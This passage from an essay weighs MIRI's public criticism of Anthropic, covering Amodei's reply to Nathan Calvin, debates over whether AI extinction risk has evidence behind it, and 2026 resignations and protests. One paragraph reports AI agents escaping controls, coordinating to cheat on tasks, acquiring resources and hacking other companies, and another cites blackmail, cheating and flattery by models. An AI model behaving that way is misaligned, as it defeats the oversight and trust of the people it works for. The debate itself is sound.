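In October 2026, Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had asked what Anthropic really was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the dropped commitment to pause, and a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place".

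Amodei answered that much of this follows from the race to the top, which he said works far better when the company doing it is at the frontier. He then listed decisions Anthropic had made in the past year to its own disadvantage. It had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models and delayed the release of Mythos. It had clashed with the US Department of War, backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, and contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call for slower progress. He defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility and took responsibility for the last three of Calvin's items,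 which he said Anthropic could have handled better.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. They are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. They are weaker evidence that it is trying to change the race, which is what Soares asks about, because most of them show it running the race more carefully. SB 53 is an exception, since it binds competitors too.

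The best evidence that Anthropic is trying to change the race is Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. In January he had written, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, that the intensity of the race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks". By September he was asking all the labs to slow down. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought he had not gone nearly far enough. She pointed to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by alchemy.

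Anthropic has been slow to include the proposal in its lobbying. In October, a draft federal bill that the company had shared with congressional offices leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that some ideas were missing because they were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn the ideas on pacing into policy language. The omission is understandable a month after the essay, but a company doing everything in its power to change the circumstances would be unlikely to leave those ideas out for long.

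Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* why this may be hard for Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 because the company's leaders seemed sincerely altruistic, and still believes they are. But people who think their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to compromise on safety when it would slow the company down. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because the more trustworthy those rivals seem, the weaker the case for outrunning them. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's hawkish views of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation at home and abroad. If so, entry would have lowered the chance of a halt, in the terms of the illustration.

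This is one person's judgment, and the same letter gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices. Anthropic had let in outside evaluators, moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, and delayed its next frontier pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model), which goes further than holding back a finished model.

MIRI has not answered Amodei's January essay with a formal rebuttal of the race to the top, but the longtime employee mentioned above objected that the essay misstates Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Amodei had warned that belief in doom can be self-fulfilling. The employee replied that Amodei's pessimism about the United States and China agreeing not to build superintelligence can be self-fulfilling too, since governments are less likely to attempt an agreement that a leading lab calls hopeless.

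### Whether the danger has evidence behind it

These arguments all assume that the danger is real. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have a stake in the answer because they run the AI company Mechanize, dispute this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables where data is needed. If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts disaster from future systems but nothing testable about present ones, no observation could count against it. Barnett and colleagues also find the supplement's six examples unconvincing, because blackmail, cheating and flattery are human failings and so hardly signs of an alien mind.

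They also reject the book's comparison of training with evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. Learning does the same in a person, so a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also see no sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it can't take over the world. AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find faults and fix them. OpenAI made its models far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

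The supplement, written before the critique, answers some of these points. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could explain away a colleague's gift of cookies as a possible plot to poison the office. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has trained the colleague on millions of examples to seem generous. Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly, arguing that people who enslaved dragons would be no safer if the dragons grew up slowly. The dragon analogy is not much stronger than the cookie one, since it assumes that nothing learned from a young dragon applies to an adult one.

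Events since then partly support both sides. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 groups of AI agents escaped controls at OpenAI, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and hacked other companies. In late 2025 Barnett and colleagues had written that people rarely, if ever, caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That remains true, but the agents did many other things that the book gives reason to expect. People could still find out and shut the agents down, as Barnett and colleagues expected for the middle stage. The repairs may still fail on a system that no one can shut down.

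Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, their argument is a weak defense of Anthropic. Their example of successful repair is OpenAI, and if ordinary commercial testing makes AI safe, the world has less need of an especially careful lab. Anthropic's justification holds only if the problem is hard enough that careless companies would fail but easy enough that a careful one would succeed. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problem is difficult but solvable with its methods, and that if the problem is well beyond those methods, "things look rather grim for everyone".

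## Whether open criticism does more good than harm

Someone can agree with Soares that Anthropic's caution does not justify racing and still think he should tell the company so in private. A private critic keeps access to the company's decision-makers, who may stop listening if the company is attacked in public. MIRI decided to speak candidly in public in 2024, before its leaders had written much about Anthropic, and its reasons had more to do with governments than with companies.

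### MIRI's case for blunt speech

In its May 2024 Communications Strategy, MIRI noted that politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, and it feared that this process would reduce most laws meant to prevent extinction to ineffective compromises. It thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore wanted first to reach policymakers, their staff, and the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience. It also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians respond to voters' demands.

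Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager, who wrote the strategy, to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. The manager gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organizations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. Second, audiences no longer responded to ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most important, MIRI was asking for a worldwide halt, and it believed that only the full message would persuade anyone to take so drastic a step.

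MIRI accepted that its candor might lead people to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but thought its reputation for straight talk would survive. It also admitted that it was new to this work, was very likely making some mistakes, and found it hard to measure which channels were effective. The first commenter on the forum copy of MIRI's strategy praised its honesty but rejected its premise, putting the chance of doom below 20 percent.

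In a 2025 essay published by MIRI, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people who work on AI policy to say what they believe "loudly and often". He argued that listeners notice shame, so a speaker who treats their belief in the danger as embarrassing teaches others to dismiss it. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years.

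Soares's best evidence was the advance response to his book with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet endorse it in public. The endorsements suggest that serious people outside the field will listen to a blunt warning, though praising the book did not commit them to supporting any policy.

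Soares also discussed SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill real force. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because a request for annual reports looks "fishy" when it comes from people who expect everyone to die. He conceded that the episode fitted both explanations. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

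The two friends may also have been judging by different goals. Diplomacy may well be the better way to pass a modest law, as supporters of the later SB 53 might argue, but MIRI does not believe modest laws will prevent extinction. Soares adds that by cowardice he means leaving things out, and that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. His argument therefore supports telling people that Anthropic's work may kill them, but gives no particular support to calling the company's communications "slimy", as he did in November 2026.

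### Why a careful lab gets in the way

Neither text mentions Anthropic, and people can be frank about a danger without attacking a company. The case for criticizing Anthropic needs a further argument about how its behavior affects what the public believes. When a company warns of extinction and keeps building AI, listeners may conclude that it does not believe its own warnings, or that it has the danger under control.

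Soares has said much the same about the labs in general. In an online discussion with lab researchers, he distinguished a lab that admits to a lot of risk from one that begs governments to shut down every lab, including itself. He said several elected officials had remarked to him that no lab was doing the latter. He also worried that alignment researchers who sound cheerful on podcasts give the false impression that scientists have things under control.

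Rob Bensinger, the longtime MIRI employee who proposed judging Anthropic by its average statement, applied the point to the company in 2026. He works on MIRI's communications but was speaking for himself. He wrote that messages suggesting Anthropic has things covered are potentially "destructive of society's ability to orient to what's happening". He thinks the company should check every tweet for any hint of business as usual, because he considers that impression more dangerous than an ordinary risk to its reputation. He does not ask Anthropic to call alignment hopeless, and says his criticism holds even if the company has a chance of solving it.

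If Soares and Bensinger are right, a good reputation makes the problem worse, because people might reasonably take more comfort from a careful company's decision to keep building than from a reckless one's. This is plausible, but the evidence is largely conversations that Soares is not free to describe in full.

### Objections and replies

Open criticism risks falling hardest on the company that discloses the most. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic's critics rely on its warnings, test results and employees' estimates of the risk, and a rival that notices this may decide to publish less.

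Bensinger replies that Anthropic's defenders set the bar too low. He grants that the company is more candid than OpenAI and the average corporation. But he thinks a company that endangers everyone must raise "the loudest possible alarm bells" before anyone can begin to justify its work, whereas Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate only when an interviewer asked for it. His argument explains why Anthropic might deserve criticism, but criticism would still give labs an incentive to keep quiet. Laws requiring the same disclosures from every lab would do more to reduce that incentive, since no lab could then avoid criticism by publishing less.

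Public criticism may also reduce influence inside the labs. In her dissent from MIRI's 2024 update, Thiergart expected such influence to achieve more than regulation over one to three years. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind told Soares that senior figures may come to see researchers who embarrass their employer as radical troublemakers, and that an internal memo might achieve more.

Soares agreed that working from inside is probably better for researchers with little public profile. He thought those who do give interviews should mention, at least in passing, that they would prefer the world to stop. If their company barred them from speaking because of this, he thought they should consider resigning and saying why. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind sided with him. This person had been afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, often without being able to say exactly what they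 feared, and had come to believe that quiet influence achieves little in the long run and may even strengthen the taboo.

MIRI has also tried private criticism. Bensinger says that many milder conversations over the years did not lead Anthropic or its funders to seriously change course. When MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, people answered that supporting the new lab was crucial because they did not trust the head of DeepMind. This is one side's account, and it doesn't show that a public campaign would have worked better.

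The period Thiergart's forecast covers is nearly over. Governments have not agreed to a halt, while Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and paused some releases. That fits her prediction, but the company took these steps in a year of intense public criticism, so they can't be credited to quiet persuasion alone. That year it also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

Another critic told Bensinger that MIRI would use whatever support it gained for "knifing other safety advocates" while OpenAI's Sam Altman built AGI anyway. Bensinger doubted that criticism from MIRI's staff would make a key Anthropic researcher give up or make the company lose its lead. He also pointed out that Amodei had opened his January essay by attacking what seemed to be Yudkowsky and Soares's position.

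The same exchanges showed a more ordinary harm. Bensinger apologized for a "sloppy" post that had made his criticism of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which Anthropic drew many early employees, sound harsher than he intended. He had also thought one reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was broadly content with the labs. Another safety researcher reminded him that the reviewer had called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important" and thought the labs reckless and incompetent about such risks. Bensinger thanked the researcher for the correction. When blunt critics are wrong about what their opponents believe, they give people who half agree with them a reason to stop listening.

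In a comment on the 2024 update, one reader warned that apparent progress in alignment, whether real or fake, could also discredit MIRI so badly that it could no longer raise any other danger from AI. Everyone else calling for a pause might lose credibility too. The reader still put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, which they thought more than enough to justify a pause.

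Another commenter replied that if MIRI turns out to be wrong, people should trust it less. A respondent from MIRI added that MIRI's case does not depend only on the claim that alignment is generations away. The respondent said policymakers can more easily confirm that alignment is unsolved, that experts have no agreed solution, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. The respondent did not want to shift attention to people misusing AI, because governments worried about the wrong people controlling it may conclude that the right people should race to build it first.

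The reader's fear looks more pressing now than it did in 2024. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that their more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. People who see chatbots doing as they are told may decide that MIRI was wrong, even though its prediction is about superintelligence. The simpler claim that nobody has solved the problem would be much easier to defend after such progress than a confident forecast that nobody will solve it in time.

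Zach Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, made a different complaint when the book appeared in September 2025. He was grateful to Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, but wrote that "presenting doom as a foregone conclusion" does not help solve the problem. He cited estimates from 2022 that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at between 0.4 and 3 percent. He thought certainty about doom leaves no room for AI's benefits and distracts from other dangers, such as authoritarian seizures of power. But he conceded to MIRI that most people would not accept even a 0.3 percent chance of losing those they love.

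Readers of the book objected that it repeatedly says doom is not inevitable, and that its title is conditional. One of them suggested that Robinson meant only that humanity's fate would be uncertain even if somebody built superintelligence with current methods. If so, he was disputing the size of the risk, and the complaint about discouragement is much weaker.

There is better evidence of discouragement among researchers. One commenter on the 2024 update said that MIRI, by giving up on alignment, had demoralized many young people who might have worked on it. Another also admitted to feeling demoralized but intended to keep working and did not blame MIRI for saying what it believed. MIRI asks people to act, but it directs them toward politics and away from the research that Anthropic considers most useful.

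### The break with Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who resigned after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said publicly in early September that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked researchers at the labs to stop telling themselves that it was happening anyway and to "call for different conditions". Soares demanded something similar of Anthropic two months later.

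*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the announcement quickly prompted other employees to speak out. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." MIRI had been asking lab employees to make plain statements like these. Both men made them while still working at Anthropic, so employees can sometimes speak frankly without resigning.

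The concern also reached Darren Jones, a British politician, who called in September for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Jones wanted safe and regulated development and said he had never favored banning innovation, so his treaty would fall well short of an international halt. In October Yoshua Bengio went further than Coxon and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs altogether. If many follow his advice, the labs will lose the people through whom Thiergart hoped to influence them.

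On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while warning that it could escape human control. The signatories say Anthropic uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the signatories single out Anthropic because only it presents itself as a safety company.

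Some of the accusations are stronger than others. The charge that Anthropic is racing toward recursive self-improvement has some support, because the company disclosed in its November filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it announced the February rewrite openly, so the word "quietly" is unfair. On lobbying, the Future of Life Institute points out in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that Anthropic would not back SB 1047 until legislators had removed key provisions. Amodei can answer that the company later argued for a stronger SB 53.

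About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included Soares, who signed as MIRI's president, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face. The organizers could bring them together because the text mentions neither extinction nor a halt. Verdon can object to Anthropic's power and still want others to build superintelligence sooner. In 2024 MIRI had left coalition-building to others because it feared diluting its message, but Soares now joined a coalition whose statement omitted MIRI's main point. He returned to the danger to humanity in his own essay, which he posted on LessWrong the next day and which focused on that danger.

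None of this visibly deterred investors at first. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, while more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Its value has since fallen toward $1 trillion, but share prices move for many reasons. When *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company's split with its former allies, a spokesperson restated the race-to-the-top argument and said Anthropic remained "true to our vision", but did not address the individual charges.

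No one knows how much MIRI contributed to this revolt. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which MIRI helped to build, so many of them had probably encountered its arguments long before. But Coxon's stated reasons came from his own experience of two labs. More than 1,300 lab employees had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and the AI industry was under closer scrutiny partly because its models had broken into other companies' systems. Any of these could have turned people against Anthropic without MIRI's help.

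Public criticism had a clearer effect in October, when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in detail to Nathan Calvin's list of nine complaints. As Mowshowitz records, Amodei wrote that "something would be wrong" if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day, and called strong resistance to corporate power healthy in a free society. He was writing a few weeks before the MisAnthropic Statement, to a critic he considered constructive and honest, so he was not endorsing the criticism that followed. Calvin's complaints were specific enough for Amodei to accept some and dispute others, which is harder to do with the charge that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".
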